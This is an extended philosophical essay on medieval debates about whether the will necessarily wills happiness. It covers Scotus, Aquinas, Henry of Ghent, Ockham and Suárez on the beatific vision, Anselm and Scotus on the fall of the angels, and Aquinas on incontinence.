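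His works differ over whether she could reject it. In the *Lectura*, an earlier version of his lectures, he says that the will cannot will against happiness, though it can refrain from willing it. In the *Ordinatio* he says that *perhaps* it cannot, but he then gives a different answer, that nobody has proved that the will cannot reject a good with no bad side, just as nobody has proved that it cannot will something with no good in it. He had included the comparison with seeing a sound there, in a passage he crossed out. He uses it again in the *Quodlibet*, where he says that one *could* concede that the will cannot reject such an object.

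Scotus clearly allows that people can abstain from willing happiness. He never asserts in these texts that they can will against it, and he usually denies that they can or is willing to grant the denial. He goes furthest in the *Ordinatio*, where he says only that the impossibility of willing against happiness is unproved. This caution does not weaken his case against necessity, because the power to abstain is enough for it.

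William of Ockham was less cautious. Koszkało reports that he argued a person can come to believe that no happiness is possible beyond the condition we now see ourselves in. She can then judge that she should reject anything incompatible with that condition, and so will against happiness. But this may not be a rejection of happiness itself. A runner who thinks nobody can run a mile in three minutes may refuse to train for it without objecting to running that fast.

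### Henry of Ghent on a free necessity

Henry of Ghent took a position between those of Aquinas and Duns Scotus. Scotus notes that Henry thinks the will tends to its end freely, while others think it does so naturally, and that both sides agree it does so necessarily. Because Henry thinks the will moves itself, he can treat it as the source even of an act it cannot avoid.

In *Martin Pickavé on Henry of Ghent and Freedom*, a podcast interview, Pickavé and Adamson discuss the blessed in heaven. Pickavé says that loving God is supposed to be the highest human act, so it is hard to believe that it is unfree, yet the blessed cannot decide to watch television instead. He adds that freedom is a kind of perfection. If so, a person who cannot turn away from what is best need not be less free than one who can.

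Soliani quotes Henry as saying that the will has such a love by nature because we love limited goods only because they share in goodness as such, which exists perfectly in God alone. Scotus replies in the *Quodlibet* that this does not make the love of the end necessary. A student might take chemistry because she wants to be a doctor, although she could have wanted to be something else. In the same way, a person could will happiness contingently and still will everything else for its sake.

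Scotus opens his case in the *Ordinatio* by arguing that nature and will act in opposite ways, so the will cannot will its end by natural necessity. He then observes that this argument does not rule out other kinds of necessity, so he also needs the argument from obstacles. In the *Quodlibet* he says outright that freedom in the will is compatible with necessity. He has in mind a will that holds to its object with complete firmness, as he thinks God's will does. Pini (2021), in *Duns Scotus on free will and human agency*, stresses that any account of Scotus's idea of freedom has to include this compatibility as well as the power to do otherwise.

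Scotus and Henry therefore disagree mainly about whether ordinary human wills have this firmness towards happiness. The argument from obstacles is more effective against Henry than against Aquinas. Aquinas can say that the object contributes to the necessity, which is therefore incomplete until the object is present to the mind. Henry treats the thought of the object as a mere condition, so the whole necessity must come from the will. He then has to explain why a will so firmly attached to happiness lets the intellect stop thinking of it.

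### How much Aquinas has already conceded

Aquinas agrees with Scotus that a person need not be willing happiness at any given moment, because she need not be thinking of it. They disagree because Scotus extends the claim to a person who is thinking of happiness.

Scotus argues that an agent can refrain from willing happiness even while she is thinking of it. Aquinas allows that she can stop willing it by turning her thoughts elsewhere. Scotus quotes Augustine's saying that nothing is so much in the will's power as the will itself, and infers that if she can control her willing through her thoughts, she must also be able to control it directly. But indirect control does not always bring direct control. A man can stop seeing a wall by shutting his eyes, but not while he is looking at it. Scotus would say that the will differs from sight because the will is the power that does the controlling.

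Aquinas can probably also accept direct control. He says that reason can find something good in not willing as well as in willing. So the woman who thinks about happiness can see some good in leaving the matter for now, and can will to leave it. She would then be exercising the freedom he already grants her.

But in deciding to put the question off, she wills something. This meets Aquinas's condition, "if it wills anything at all", so he has to say that she wills happiness after all. He can say so because he believes that people want everything they want for the sake of their last end. She puts the question off because she is tired, and rest is part of her complete good. For Scotus, she can will to put it off without directing that act to happiness, and so she wills something without willing happiness.

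Part of the difference between Aquinas and Scotus is verbal. Aquinas does not require an agent to think of happiness whenever she acts, so Scotus's complaint that every act would become an act of referring one thing to another does not apply to his view. Scotus also accepts a permanent inclination to happiness, which Aquinas might regard as much of what he himself meant.

Soliani goes further in Aquinas's defence. On his reading, Aquinas describes the structure of the will, which is open to good as such, while Scotus describes a sequence of psychological acts and treats good in general as one good beside others. This defence works well for the claim that people see whatever they will as good, since our wandering attention is no evidence against that. It works less well for the claim about happiness, because Aquinas also says that people want a *complete* good and want other things for its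 sake. A person could see some good in each thing she wills without wanting it as part of a complete good.

Aquinas and Scotus thus disagree about whether every choice serves the chooser's happiness, and Aquinas's concession about exercise does not settle the matter. They also disagree about why people are free towards ordinary goods. For Aquinas, the woman can decline the job because it lacks something. Scotus holds that the will assents to a greater good as freely as to a lesser one, so she could decline the job even if it lacked nothing, though she might have no ground for rejecting it.

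## The mind that sees God

A philosopher who puts aside an essay on happiness to answer a letter has only been thinking about a perfect good, not seeing one. Medieval theologians believed that the good angels, and human beings in heaven, see God, and they called this the beatific vision, from the Latin for "making happy". By their account it is the only case in which someone fully sees the perfect good, so it directly tests whether seeing that good compels the will.

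The intellect, not the eye, sees God. Duns Scotus, in *On the Beatific Vision*, explains why this sight must be direct. People can think about a thing in the abstract whether or not it exists, so if happiness lay in abstract thought, someone could be happy in a thing that did not exist. Abstract thought also reaches only a likeness of its object, and a man with a photograph of his wife may still long to see her. The usual phrase for direct sight, "face to face", comes from a letter by the apostle Paul, who contrasts it with seeing "through a glass, darkly".

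Theologians called those who see God the blessed, and agreed that they love him for his own sake and never stop. Heaven was meant to be permanent, and a person who might lose it by doing wrong would not have everything she wanted. Braekman (2021), in *La liberté de la volonté dans la vision béatifique*, quotes William of Ockham's statement of the problem. If the blessed could either love God or not, they could fail to love him when they ought to, and so they could sin. Theologians disagreed about whether the sight of God itself rules this out or whether God does something else to prevent it.

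### Aquinas on love without alternatives

For Aquinas, as Hoffmann and Michon explain, the blessed see that God is the essence of goodness and so cannot help loving him. His theory gives two reasons for this. The blessed see God too clearly for him to look like a partial good, and they understand that they can be happy only by loving him. The second reason would hold even if perfect objects had no special power over the will, but it requires that people necessarily want to be happy, which Scotus denies.

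Aquinas still calls this love free, as he does the desire for happiness, because it comes from the person's own will. He says the same of God, who necessarily loves his own goodness. It would be odd for a Christian to conclude that God is less free in this than a person choosing what to eat. Hoffmann and Michon also cite Augustine's claim that being unable to sin is a greater freedom than being able not to sin. An honest cashier who could never bring herself to steal from the till does not seem less free than one who has to resist the temptation every evening. Aquinas accepts that freedom from sin matters, though he rarely discusses it.

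The blessed lack free choice about whether to love God. Aquinas thinks nobody earns merit for what she could not avoid, so their love cannot earn them merit. He can accept this because he regards heaven as the reward for choices people made before they got there.

A harder problem comes from Aquinas's claim in the *Summa* that no object compels a person to will at all. In *De veritate* he likewise extends the freedom to will or not to will to every object in every state of human nature. Francisco Suárez therefore counted him among those who hold that the blessed can suspend their love of God. Braekman points out that neither passage discusses the vision of God, so they are not enough evidence for this reading. The passages can also be reconciled with the rest of Aquinas. In this life, thinking about happiness is only a partial good, so someone can put it off. But Aquinas holds that happiness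 consists in seeing God, so a blessed person who stopped seeing him would be giving up happiness itself, which she could have no reason to do.

### Scotus on a clearer view of the same object

Duns Scotus cannot use his argument from the stone that removes its obstacle here, because the blessed do not turn their attention away from God. He uses other arguments in the question on enjoyment.

One argument starts from the premise that a power acts in the same way towards all its objects. A patient who takes medicine for the sake of her health must want both with the same power, or nothing in her would connect them. She wants the medicine freely. If she wanted her health in a different way, that would point to a different power, so she must want her health freely too. By this reasoning, a will that is free towards partial goods is also free towards God.

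Scotus records a reply that limits the argument. The will may always act *freely*, as opposed to by nature, and yet act necessarily towards one object and contingently towards another. He cannot easily dismiss this, since he thinks freedom and necessity coexist in God. Ockham rejects the principle as a general rule because he believes God's one will necessarily produces the Holy Spirit and contingently creates the world.

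Scotus has a better argument, which concerns a change in one person. Paul writes of being caught up into heaven, and medieval readers took him to have seen God for a short time. Scotus supposes that Paul had as much charity, the supernatural gift by which a person loves God, during this experience as before it. Paul had loved God without having to, and nothing in his will changed, so Scotus concludes that he did not have to love God during the experience either. Whatever makes an act necessary must lie in the power that chiefly produces it, which for love is the will. Clearer sight is a change in the intellect, and in effect it brings God nearer to the will. A fire heats a pot more strongly when the pot is closer, but no more necessarily, and in the same way seeing God makes a person's love more intense without making it necessary.

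Aquinas has a good answer to the comparison with the fire. When the believer who finds prayer dull sees God, she no longer has anything to weigh against him, so her reasons have changed and not just the strength of her attraction. Scotus would say that she has lost her reasons for rejecting God but can still abstain from willing him. This is the same disagreement they had about willing against a thing and merely not willing it.

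Some of Scotus's opponents claimed that even God could not give someone the vision of God without love for him. Scotus replies that seeing and loving are distinct, and that there is no contradiction in seeing God without loving him. This answers their claim, but it does not rule out the weaker claim that the vision necessarily leads to love unless God intervenes. In the same way, fire necessarily burns dry straw, even if God could stop it by a miracle.

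Scotus holds that the will of a person who sees God does not necessarily enjoy him "as far as depends on its own part", so something other than the will may keep the blessed in that enjoyment. Buch (2023), in *Relacionalidad y trascendencia de la libertad en el pensamiento de Duns Escoto*, reports that Scotus compares the blessed to stones and metals deep inside the earth, which rest there immovably, and a good person in this life to a heavy body on the surface, which can still move. Buch also reports a note in which Scotus says that the will receives this enjoyment and does not, strictly speaking, produce it, because no creature can reach the highest good unless God grants it. This suggests that God's gift keeps the blessed in their enjoyment, though Scotus does not say so outright in the note.

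### Ockham's two scenarios

Ockham openly discusses God's role. He calls an act free if the agent could produce it or not produce it while everything else stayed the same, and he thinks a human will left to itself always has this power. Braekman describes two scenarios based on this view.

One possibility is that God wholly causes the blessed person's love and her will only receives it. Then she cannot reject God, because nobody can love and hate the same thing at once, and she cannot stop loving him, because the love does not depend on her. Braekman takes this to be Ockham's account of actual blessedness, though Ockham presents it as a hypothesis.

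If God shows himself to a person but withholds the enjoyment and leaves her will to its own nature, she can love him or reject him. Ockham says that even if she loves him, this love does not make her blessed. The love would be in her power, so if it made her blessed, she could alternate between happiness and misery as she pleased.

Ockham argues that the will could still reject God in heaven, because sinners can reject happiness in this life. That is weak evidence, since sinners do not see God, and the question is whether seeing him makes a difference. Ockham also has to explain why anyone would reject a God she sees clearly, because he agrees that people reject only what seems harmful or wrong to them. He answers that God can be harmful *to her*, or seem so, since he could punish her with pain and the loss of happiness. Similarly, a defendant may see that the judge is perfectly fair and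 still wish that someone else were trying her case.

This example shows that "good from every point of view" is ambiguous, because an object can be faultless and still be bad for a particular person. Aquinas cannot ignore the difference, since he says in *On Evil* that an object moves a person only if she sees it as both good and suitable. His best reply is that Ockham's scenario is impossible. If happiness consists in seeing God, someone who sees him already has the happiness that the punishment would take away. Ockham holds that our end is the enjoyment that comes from the vision, so he can describe a person who sees God and is wretched.

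John Lutterell, a chancellor of Oxford, included in a list of Ockham's dangerous teachings the thesis that someone who sees God can reject and even hate him. He left out the condition that God is not causing that person to love him. Kilcullen, in *Ockham's Philosophical Theology*, also states the thesis without this condition, and adds that Ockham thought people can will evil as evil. Braekman answers similar readings by arguing that Ockham never says anyone can be blessed and reject God at the same time, and that the texts do not show that he thought people could will evil as such.

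### Suárez's reply

More than two centuries after Ockham, Suárez agrees that the blessed necessarily love God and asks whether this necessity comes only from God's outside help or from the vision itself. He takes Ockham to hold that an object can determine what a person wills but never whether she wills, so that the blessed could suspend their love of God but could not hate him. Braekman notes that this is not quite Ockham's view. For Ockham, the blessed cannot suspend their love because God wholly causes it, while a will left to itself could even reject God.

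Suárez's own argument covers both rejecting and abstaining:

1. A person can reject an object only if she sees something bad in it.
2. Someone who sees God clearly sees nothing bad in him.
3. She can suspend her love only if suspending it seems advantageous in some way.
4. While she sees God, suspending her love cannot seem advantageous in any way.
5. So she can neither reject God nor suspend her love.

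Steps 3 and 4 close the gap that Scotus found in the argument from the absence of defects. The committee member who abstains normally has a reason, such as not knowing enough about the motion. Scotus's person who waits to see an object more distinctly also has a reason, but the blessed cannot share it, because they already see God clearly. Scotus could deny step 3 and say that merely not acting requires no reason. People often do fail to act without having a reason, but usually through inattention, as when someone forgets to water a plant, and the blessed are not inattentive.

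Step 4 is easier to doubt. A blessed person might see some good in holding back for a moment to show that her love is her own. This good would be tiny beside God, but small goods can also attract people. To rule this out, Suárez needs God to contain every good, so that holding back would gain her nothing she does not already have. A merely flawless object, like the excellent cup of tea, would not be enough.

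Suárez answers Ockham's punishing God by denying that God can look harmful to anyone who sees him clearly. He could also have used his own definition of the love that the blessed have for God. He calls it the love of friendship, which wants the good of the one it loves for that one's own sake. A defendant who fears her sentence has a reason to want a different judge for herself, but no reason to wish the judge ill.

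Suárez also argues that an infinite good has the power to move the will in the most perfect way, and so draws it necessarily. This argument is less convincing, because he agrees that in this life no object can determine whether a person wills at all. If no finite amount of goodness can do that, he has to explain why an infinite amount could.

Braekman concludes that, for Suárez, God as the object seen is the total cause of the love the blessed have for him, and their will is purely receptive. But in the passages on causation that Braekman quotes, Suárez says that the same act comes from both the will, which produces it, and the end, for the sake of which the will produces it. If this is also true in heaven, the blessed produce their own love, and Suárez can call it theirs in the way Aquinas does.

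### Freedom against security

Aquinas and Suárez hold that seeing God makes the blessed secure in their blessedness and leaves them no alternative to loving him. Braekman reads Suárez as openly accepting this and treating the inability to sin, not freedom, as the essence of blessedness.

In Ockham's account, too, the blessed have no alternative to loving God. His principle that no object binds the will would matter only for someone who saw God and whose will God left alone. And if God wholly causes their love, the blessed are not its source, so they lack even the freedom that Aquinas leaves them. Ockham answers, following Anselm, that the power to sin is no part of freedom. The blessed are free from sin and misery, and they still have choices where no sin is possible. This explains why their condition is good, but it does not make their love their own act.

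Scotus keeps the will's own power intact, so the blessed lose the least freedom in his account. Their security must then come from outside the will, as it does in Ockham. Kilcullen explains that Ockham distinguishes God's absolute power, which is the power to do anything that involves no contradiction, from his ordained power, which is the power to do what accords with the decisions he has made. God could use his absolute power to withhold enjoyment from someone who sees him, so the blessed are safe only because he has decided not to. Believers may find that secure enough, but they would have to rely on the decision alone, because in Kilcullen's judgment nothing in God's nature, as Ockham conceives it, limits how he treats creatures.

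### The case without the belief

A reader who does not believe in the vision cannot treat it as evidence about the will. Ockham himself says that natural reason cannot prove human beings capable of it. Each of these thinkers uses the theory of the will he already holds to work out what would happen.

The dispute helps specify when an object would compel someone. It would do so only if it were faultless in itself and good for her, and she had no reason at all to leave it alone. No job, meal or friendship is like this, if only because each takes time from something else. A non-believer can therefore grant Suárez that a perfect good would determine even whether a person wills, without having to deny that her ordinary choices are free.

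She also has reason to care where such a necessity comes from. Suppose two students cannot help admiring their teacher, one because he sees how kind she is and the other because a hypnotist has fixed the feeling in him. They may behave alike for years, but if she became cruel, only the hypnotised student would go on admiring her. Like the first student, Aquinas's blessed love God because of what they see, though they cannot stop loving him. If God wholly causes the love, as in Ockham's first scenario, it need not depend on what they see.

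## The fall of an angel: wrong choice without ignorance or passion

Aquinas and Suárez held that nobody who sees God clearly can turn away from him. Christians also believed that some angels had turned away and become devils. Theologians could accept both claims because they thought the angels made their first choice before they saw God.

Hoffmann finds the standard version of the story in Peter Lombard's *Sentences*, the twelfth-century textbook on which future masters of theology had to lecture. God created all the angels good, and for a short time they lived without misery but did not yet see God directly. Then they made their first free choice. Some held to God out of love, and God made them unable to sin. Others sinned through pride and envy, and could never again have a good will. Lucifer, the highest angel, sinned first by wanting to be God's equal, and the others consented to his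 sin.

A reader can study the case without believing the story. As Hoffmann points out, theologians could learn only from revelation that angels had sinned, but philosophers can ask whether such a sin is possible.

### What the case removes

A patient who has judged that he should give up sweets may still eat one the next day. Aristotle offers several explanations for this. The patient may not really know what is good for him, a craving may interfere with his thinking, or years of bad habits may have distorted what seems worth having. None of these applies to an angel, who has an excellent mind, no body and no past in which to form bad habits. Hoffmann says that Aristotle would have found it absurd to suppose that a purely intellectual being could go wrong.

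The angel's case also removes the influence of earlier wrongdoing. Timpe (2018), in *The Arbitrariness of the Primal Sin*, gives the example of Gene, a glutton who finishes a carton of ice cream and goes back to the freezer for more, although he knows better. The greed he has encouraged in himself for years partly explains his choice. Even Adam and Eve had a tempter who was already bad. The first angel to sin had neither a bad character nor a bad companion, so any explanation of his choice must lie in his intellect, his will and the object he wanted.

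The angel's fall is difficult for intellectualists and voluntarists alike to explain. If choices follow judgments, the angel must have judged badly, and critics will ask why God should punish him for a mistake. If he judged well and chose badly anyway, it is hard to see what attracted him to that choice. According to Hoffmann, most of the medieval authors he studies reject "clear-eyed evildoing", which means doing evil in full awareness that it is evil and will harm oneself. They think something also goes wrong in the sinner's thinking.

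### Anselm's angel with one will

Anselm of Canterbury wrote about the problem in *De casu diaboli* (*On the Fall of the Devil*), a dialogue that the St. Anselm Institute's *Our Imperfect Freedom* dates to between 1080 and 1086. In it, a teacher asks a student to imagine God building an angel in stages. The blog post *Anselm's 'On the Fall of the Devil' and the Will for Happiness* (2013) explains that the "wills" God gives the angel are dispositions, meaning standing inclinations to want certain things rather than separate acts of wanting.

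Suppose that God gives the angel only the will for happiness, or for his own benefit. Anselm's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The angel can want something only as happiness or as a way to it.
2. Nothing else in him could incline him to refuse happiness or to settle for less of it.
3. So he necessarily wants to be happy, and as happy as he thinks he can be.
4. Nobody is just or unjust because of what he necessarily wants.
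5. So this angel is neither just nor unjust.

If being God's equal looked to him like the greatest happiness, he would have to want that too, and nobody could blame him.

Anselm then supposes that God gives the angel only the will for justice. This angel would always want what is right, but he would want it necessarily, so Anselm again concludes that he would be neither just nor unjust.

The second half of the argument is surprising, since Anselm also thinks that the good angels are still just even though they can no longer sin. Wood (2016), in *Anselm of Canterbury on the fall of the devil*, explains that for Anselm a free action must start with the agent, and no one else may cause it, not even God. An angel with only one inclination carries out what God put in him. If God gives him two that can conflict, the angel himself must decide how much weight to give each. The good angels made that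 decision before they became unable to sin, so their willing comes from them.

The woman with the job offer would face a similar decision if she had promised a colleague not to apply. She wants the salary, and she also wants to treat her colleague fairly. Timpe discusses Katherin Rogers's interpretation of Anselm, which describes the desire for justice as a desire that one's other desires be as they ought to be. On this account, the woman can still want the money, but she should not want it at her colleague's expense.

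Anselm's thought experiment shows at most that an agent needs two inclinations to be just or unjust, not that two are enough. If the wind pushes a boat north and the current pushes it east, the boat goes north-east without choosing to. Anselm has to add that the angel, unlike the boat, controls which inclination prevails.

### What the devil wanted

Lucifer had both wills, so Anselm still has to explain his choice. Augustine had said that the fallen angels fell because God did not give them perseverance, the gift of remaining good, which seems to make God responsible. Anselm replies that God offered the gift to every angel, and that the fallen angels were not given it only because they did not take it. In the same way, if John offers Tom a horse and Tom refuses it, John has not given him the horse, but only because Tom did not take it.

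Anselm thinks the devil wanted to persevere but gave up perseverance to get another good that he could not have together with it. Anselm says only that this good was a real benefit, which God later gave to the angels who had stayed loyal. The devil's choice therefore fits the guise of the good, because he wanted something attractive that he should not have wanted then, rather than injustice for its own sake.

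In Anselm's account, the devil also knew that he should not want what he chose. But Anselm argues that the angels, though they knew they would deserve punishment for sinning, could not know that God would punish them. If the devil had been certain of the punishment, Anselm says, he could not have willed something that would make him wretched. So the case shows how someone can knowingly do wrong, but not how he could knowingly make himself wretched.

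When the student asks why the devil willed what he ought not to, the teacher answers that he did so only because he willed it, and that nothing else caused him to prefer the forbidden good. According to Timpe, Rogers accepts that we can give the devil's reasons for each option but cannot explain why he preferred one to the other. She adds that we cannot explain the preference by saying his choice made one set of reasons outweigh the other, because the outweighing comes after the choice. She thinks that creatures who resemble God must partly make their own characters, and that their first choice therefore cannot be completely explained.

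Wood finds this incomplete. He thinks Anselm answers the question of how the devil's choice could be free, but that leaves the "harder problem" of how it could be rational from the devil's own point of view. If a man turns down a fortune for a slice of cake, we learn very little from hearing that he wanted both and was free to take either, because we want to know how he could want the cake more.

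The angels' preferences first came from God, and Wood sees a difficulty however God arranged them. If God made the angels prefer the forbidden good, he punished them for acting on preferences he gave them. If he made them prefer perseverance, the devil acted irrationally by his own standards. If he made the two preferences about equal, he left the angels close to falling and punished the ones who happened to choose wrongly.

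Wood tries to solve the problem with a model economists use for shoppers. One axis of a graph measures perseverance and the other measures the forbidden good. An *indifference curve* joins the combinations that an angel likes equally well, so its slope shows how much of one good he would give up for a little more of the other. A straight line marks the combinations he can get with a limited resource, perhaps attention, since the more he gives to one good, the less he has for the other. If he is rational, he chooses the point where this line touches the highest curve he can reach. Wood suggests we could count him as choosing the forbidden good outright if he takes more of it than of perseverance.

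The model describes the strength of the angel's desires better than the statement that he wanted both goods. But in Wood's account, God initially sets both the shape of the curves and the cost of each good. If these stay as God set them, they usually determine the best point, so the angel's choice is rational but God has settled it. If the angel changes them himself, we still need to know why. Replying to Wood, Barnwell argues that his solution undermines itself and does not clear God of the charge of acting like a tyrant.

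### Scotus's two affections

Duns Scotus adopts Anselm's two wills as the *affection for advantage* and the *affection for justice*. The first inclines a person to her own happiness and perfection. The second moderates the first, so that she does not have to follow it. *The Two-Wills Theory in the Franciscan Tradition* (Schumacher, 2024) translates a passage in which Scotus says that both affections are really the same will. The affection for advantage is the will considered as an appetite that follows the intellect, and the affection for justice is the will considered as free.

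If the will were only an appetite of the first kind, Scotus says, it would incline as strongly as possible to the best thing the intellect could find, as sight does to the best visible thing. Aquinas had compared the will with sight to explain how it could be free towards partial goods, but Scotus uses the comparison to describe a will that is not free. Better vision lets an eye see more without making it any freer. Similarly, an angel with only the affection for advantage might be extremely intelligent, but this would only help him find more advantageous things to want. His will would still be a natural appetite, like a stone's tendency to fall.

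Scotus says that the affection for justice lets the angel refrain from an act altogether or make it less intense. A hungry guest cannot help feeling inclined to eat, but she can wait until the others have had some, and she can take a smaller portion. Scotus thinks that the angel likewise could and should have moderated his desire for happiness.

This disagreement is about how many basic sources of motivation there are. According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, Chapter 3, “Eudaemonism,” Section 3.2.2*, a summary of a book by the philosopher John Hare, Aristotle's account of motivation has nothing like Scotus's affection for justice, which is directed at what is good in itself, whether or not it benefits the person who wants it. Aristotle thinks that people do everything for their own happiness, even if they do not describe it to themselves that way.

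Scotus credits the theory to Anselm, and most scholars agree, but Schumacher argues that Scotus changed it substantially. On her reading, Anselm follows Augustine in thinking that nobody can be fully happy without being just, so the two wills belong together. Freedom for Anselm is the power to keep one's will upright, and a person who wills evil becomes a slave to what she desires. Freedom for Scotus, she argues, is the power to hold back from the things that would make one happy.

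Schumacher finds an earlier version of Scotus's theory in John of La Rochelle, a Franciscan who wrote at Paris around 1236. John distinguished a natural will, which is bound to the goods of human nature, from a rational will, which can choose freely among such goods. He attributed the distinction to the Greek theologian John of Damascus, but Schumacher thinks this was a misreading. She concludes that Franciscans first developed the theory and that Scotus later attached Anselm's name to it.

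The resemblance between Scotus and John does not show that Scotus took the theory from him. Schumacher's case that Scotus departs from Anselm is stronger, and Anselm's thought experiment supports it. Anselm says that an angel with only the will for justice would act by necessity, like an angel with only the will for happiness. Scotus cannot easily agree, because he identifies the affection for justice with the will's freedom. On his account, an angel with only that affection would be free, though he would have no desire for advantage to moderate. Anselm also says that angels and human beings can lose justice, but for Scotus nobody could lose the affection for justice and still have a free will.

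### Aquinas on choosing without the rule

Aquinas explains the angel's sin without appealing to a second basic inclination. In the *Summa* he distinguishes two ways of choosing wrongly. Someone may choose something bad, such as adultery, and this choice always involves some ignorance or error. Or she may choose something good in the wrong way, as when someone prays without regard to the Church's rules for prayer. This second kind requires no false belief, only a failure to consider something she should have considered.

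Aquinas says that the angel went wrong in the second way. He wanted his own good, which really was good, but did not measure his desire by God's will. Aquinas suggests that the good he wanted was a happiness he could reach by his own powers, instead of one that God would give him. He was like a driver who knows the speed limit and is right to want to get home, but does not check his speed.

In an early question of *On Evil*, Aquinas compares a sinner with a carpenter who should use a ruler to cut a piece of wood straight. The carpenter goes wrong when he starts cutting without the ruler, not when he simply isn't holding it. Likewise, nobody can think about the moral rule at every moment, and a person is at fault only if she chooses without considering it.

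The angel chose a partial good in Aquinas's sense. This good did not accord with God's will, and he could have rejected it for that reason.

Hoffmann uses the case to argue that Aquinas was not an intellectual determinist. The angels had no ignorance, passions or bad habits to settle their judgments, so he concludes that, for Aquinas, nothing determined their choice in advance and it ultimately depended only on their freedom.

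A determinist could reply that initial differences among the angels may have settled which of them fell, since Lombard says that God gave them unequal powers of intellect and will. Aquinas could not accept this, because it would make God responsible for the sin. The case is therefore good evidence about what Aquinas believed, but weaker evidence that anyone can make an undetermined choice, because his reasoning relies on his belief that God does not cause sin.

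### Is the failure to consider explained?

If the angel chose badly because he did not consider the rule, we can ask why he did not consider it. Timpe examines a similar account that Scott MacDonald, who also defends a libertarian reading of Aquinas, develops from Augustine's writings. In this account, the first sinners know that God is the highest good but do not pay attention to this knowledge when they choose. MacDonald says that they have a reason for what they choose but need no reason for failing to pay attention, because failing to do something is not an act.

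Timpe replies that some failures of this kind still require an explanation. If Gene has never heard that too much sugar is bad for him, his ignorance excuses him. If he knows but no longer thinks about it, we can blame him for the years in which he taught himself not to care. Neither explanation applies to the first sinner. Timpe then asks whether the angel could have attended to his reasons:

- If he could not, his mind had a defect, and the fault lies with God who made it.
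- If he could but did not, we have no explanation of why he did not, just as Anselm has no explanation of why the devil preferred the forbidden good.

Timpe concludes that intellectualists cannot claim to explain the first sin better than voluntarists do. He gives the same reply to Brian Leftow's suggestion that angels might have passions. If the angel could not resist the passion, he was not to blame, and if he could, it remains unexplained why he did not.

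Wood adds that inattention is unlikely when so much is at stake. MacDonald's example is a man who goes for coffee with a colleague because he does not think of his promise to take his children to the park. Such lapses are common, but Wood compares the angel's to that of a museum visitor who tries to steal the *Mona Lisa* because he wants it and happens not to consider that guards are watching it and that stealing is wrong.

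Timpe repeats Rogers's criticism that a lapse of attention simply happens to the angel, so he cannot deserve blame for it. Aquinas's example of a carpenter who cuts without using his ruler answers part of this objection. Aquinas agrees that the lapse is not yet a fault, and he blames the angel for choosing without having considered the rule. But if the carpenter notices that he is not using the ruler and cuts anyway, he is no longer just inattentive, and his choice looks more like the one Anselm describes. If he does not notice, it is unclear what would have led him to stop.

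Aquinas could say that the carpenter knew he should use a ruler and was able to pick it up. We often blame careless people on these grounds, such as a surgeon who closes a wound without counting the sponges. But carelessness usually has some explanation. The surgeon may have been tired or distracted, while the angel was neither.

In the passage about the carpenter, Aquinas says that the failure to use the rule needs no cause beyond the freedom of the will. He therefore leaves something unexplained, and Timpe's conclusion about MacDonald applies to him too. Still, for an intellectualist, his account has one advantage over Anselm's. The angel can act on his final judgment, and need not weigh the forbidden good against obedience and then choose what he judges worse. Why he reached that judgment without considering the rule remains unexplained.

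### An agent with a single final aim

These accounts differ about an agent who wants everything for the sake of one thing. Anselm holds that an agent with a single inclination, whether to happiness or to justice, has to follow it and is neither just nor unjust. Scotus agrees about an agent inclined only to its own advantage. Such an agent could not hold back from whatever seemed most advantageous, or even want it a little less.

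Aquinas agrees with Anselm that the angel necessarily wants to be happy. But he thinks this desire leaves an agent free to accept or reject partial goods, so he can say that even Anselm's angel whose only will is for happiness has choices. Anselm could grant this and reply that these are not *moral* choices. A shopper who cares only about price can pick between two shops that charge the same, but she has no reason to pay more at a shop that treats its staff better.

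Aquinas can answer that happiness is a much wider aim than a low price. He thinks nobody can be completely happy unless their will accords with God's, so an angel who understands what he wants has a reason to obey even if he has no separate inclination to justice. This answer works for happiness as Aquinas defines it, but it does not apply to an agent whose only aim has nothing to do with justice, such as the shopper who wants only to save money.

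## People who act against their own happiness

Aquinas says that everybody wants to be happy, yet people seem to act against their own happiness every day. They go back to partners who treated them badly, for instance, and say beforehand that they will regret it.

McCluskey (2001), in *Happiness and Freedom in Aquinas's Theory of Action*, divides the claim that people necessarily will happiness into two parts. The first is that nobody can will misery for its own sake. The second is that happiness is the aim of everything people will to do. McCluskey notes that many readers think the facts refute this, because people often choose things they admit do not make them happy, and often choose without thinking about happiness.

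Aquinas answers both complaints in *Scriptum super Sententiis*, his early commentary on Lombard's textbook (Sydney Penner translated the relevant article in 2010). He says that the desire for happiness can be at work in a person's other desires when she is not thinking of it, just as the traveller need not keep the destination in mind. She can also seek happiness and fail to reach it, since people who want things that will in fact ruin their happiness believe that these things lead to it. In *Teleology in the Later Middle Ages*, Pasnau (2020) quotes a sermon in which Augustine makes an equally strong claim: bad people would not be bad unless they hoped that being bad would make them happy.

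These answers deal with the man who marries for money and is surprised to find himself miserable, but they work less well for someone who knows at the time that the act will make him unhappy.

### Giving in to temptation

Aristotle discussed people who give in to a desire although they know better, whom English translations usually call incontinent. They differ from the intemperate, who think they should pursue every pleasure and don't regret doing so. Aquinas accepts that incontinence happens. Braekman, in *Ockham et la possibilité de vouloir le mal sub ratione mali*, quotes Aquinas's remark that experience shows that many people act against what they know.

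In the *Summa*, Aquinas explains how they do it by adapting an idea of Aristotle's. The incontinent man has two arguments available to him, each with a general premise and a particular one:

- No fornication is lawful. This would be fornication. So I should not do it.
- Pleasure is to be pursued. This would be pleasant. So I should do it.

He accepts all four premises, and the act in front of him falls under both general ones, the prohibition of fornication and the premise about pleasure. Passion keeps him from applying the prohibition and drawing its conclusion, so he applies the premise about pleasure and acts on that. He still knows that fornication is wrong, but only as a sleeping geometer knows geometry. Aquinas says that passion can do this by distracting him, by inclining him the other way, or by changing the state of his body, as drink does.

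The man may say that he shouldn't give in even as he does. Aquinas compares him to a drunk who says profound things but can't judge what they mean. So the man acts against what he knows in general, but not against his final judgment about this act, and Aquinas can keep the link between judgment and choice.

Bernard of Clairvaux (1090–1153), an abbot and religious reformer, had given a simpler explanation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the intellect's role ends once it has shown a person what she could do. She can then choose an act even if her intellect judges that God forbids it, and Bernard thought a will unable to do this would not be a will.

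Bernard's explanation fits calm cases better. J. L. Austin described a diner at a college high table who takes two portions of an ice-cream pudding that has been cut into one portion per person. The diner need not snatch or gobble, and Austin remarks that people often give in to temptation calmly. The diner could probably explain why he should have taken only one, so he does not much resemble the drunk. Aquinas could reply that a mild desire can steer attention as well as a strong one, and that the diner is not really thinking about the guest who will go without. This may be true of many diners, but the only reason to think it true of all of them is that Aquinas's theory requires it.

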